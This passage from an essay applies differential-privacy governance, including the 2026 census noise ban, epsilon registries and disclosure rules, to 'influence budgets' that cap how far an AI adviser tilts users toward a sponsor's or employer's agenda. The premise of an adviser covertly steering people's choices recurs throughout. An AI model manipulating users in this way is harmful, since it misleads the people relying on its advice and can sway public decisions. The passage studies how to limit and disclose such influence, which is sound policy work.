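By then the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, had banned adding noise to any of the bureau's statistics. Desfontaines reproduces the June 2026 order in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. The order makes "coarsening" (publishing less detail) the preferred method and allows the bureau to withhold figures as a last resort. In Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), a department spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the data. John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, replied that coarsening was guaranteed to reduce detail drastically. The Association of Public Data Users, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)*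 (2026), argues that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding and that the order has already delayed one major survey indefinitely.

Advisers could face a similar objection, because an influence budget also depends on chance. Some users may dislike learning that chance decides whether they get the AI's own answer. Without randomness, the operator could only use rough equivalents of coarsening and withholding, such as a short list of permitted answers or a refusal.

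### Calls to publish epsilon

In 2019 Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan also proposed an "Epsilon Registry", a public record of how organisations use differential privacy. Howarth (2026), in *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments*, quotes it as the origin of the current registry. OpenDP, which develops open-source privacy software, announced that registry in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025), and NIST has proposed hosting it. As of March 2026 the group behind the hosting proposal was still revising it after public comments, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*.

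NIST's *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* proposes a registry to help the industry agree on good practice, give regulators a basis for judging new systems and encourage companies to publish their choices. Those would be good reasons for a registry of influence budgets too. But a registry records common choices, which may not be safe, and a vendor with a total of 15 could point out that the census used more.

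Epsilon means little unless the publisher also states what it covers. *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of what a privacy label should contain, criticises existing registries because they don't always state the unit of privacy, such as one person or one action. The NIST draft describes two guarantees that have the same epsilon and delta but can't be compared because their units differ.

This lets a vendor truthfully publish very different figures for the same adviser. For the tilted adviser, the figure could be anything from 0.0513, which covers one answer and would reassure most readers, to 51,300, which covers a million users who each ask one question.

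### Who should set an influence budget

Kifer and colleagues say that the size of a privacy budget and how to divide it are among the most important policy decisions in a project. The same is true of an influence budget. A vendor with a sponsor is a poor choice to make these decisions alone, because it earns more from a larger total.

The user has the best claim to set the limit on influence over her own choices, since she is the one harmed by bad advice or lost help. She could choose any total below a ceiling set by a regulator, which would protect people who never open the settings. An employer should not set the total for its staff without their agreement when the agenda comes from the employer's own instructions. Individual choice isn't enough when an agenda reaches a million people, because if it shifts a referendum, the result also binds people who never used the assistant. A public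 body would have to cap the combined influence on all users.

None of them can choose well from the number alone. When the Census Bureau planned its April 2021 trial release, it prepared the same data under both the old and new budgets so that users could see what the larger budget improved. A vendor could likewise publish answers to a standard set of questions under several budgets, next to a table like the one at the start of this section. The people choosing should include some who would bear the harm, since those who mainly want better answers will tend to favour a large total. The group should also decide how the total can be changed. According to Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census*, the Commerce Department imposed its ban without public or expert input.

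A useful disclosure would state epsilon and delta, the period and the number of people they cover, the reference adviser or agenda used for comparison, the per-answer limit, and the composition rule. It should also list the kinds of answer the budget excludes, because one unlimited subject can matter more than the limits on all the others. Anyone can then recalculate the total, and a regulator can compare two vendors on the same terms.

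The vendor should also publish the highest total that any user reached, because a per-answer limit protects the heaviest users least. A statement that 99% of users stay below some total can mislead. In an example from Kifer and colleagues, adding 99 million accounts with no activity to a dataset of one million users puts every real user in the most active 1%. A vendor with many abandoned accounts would have the same problem.
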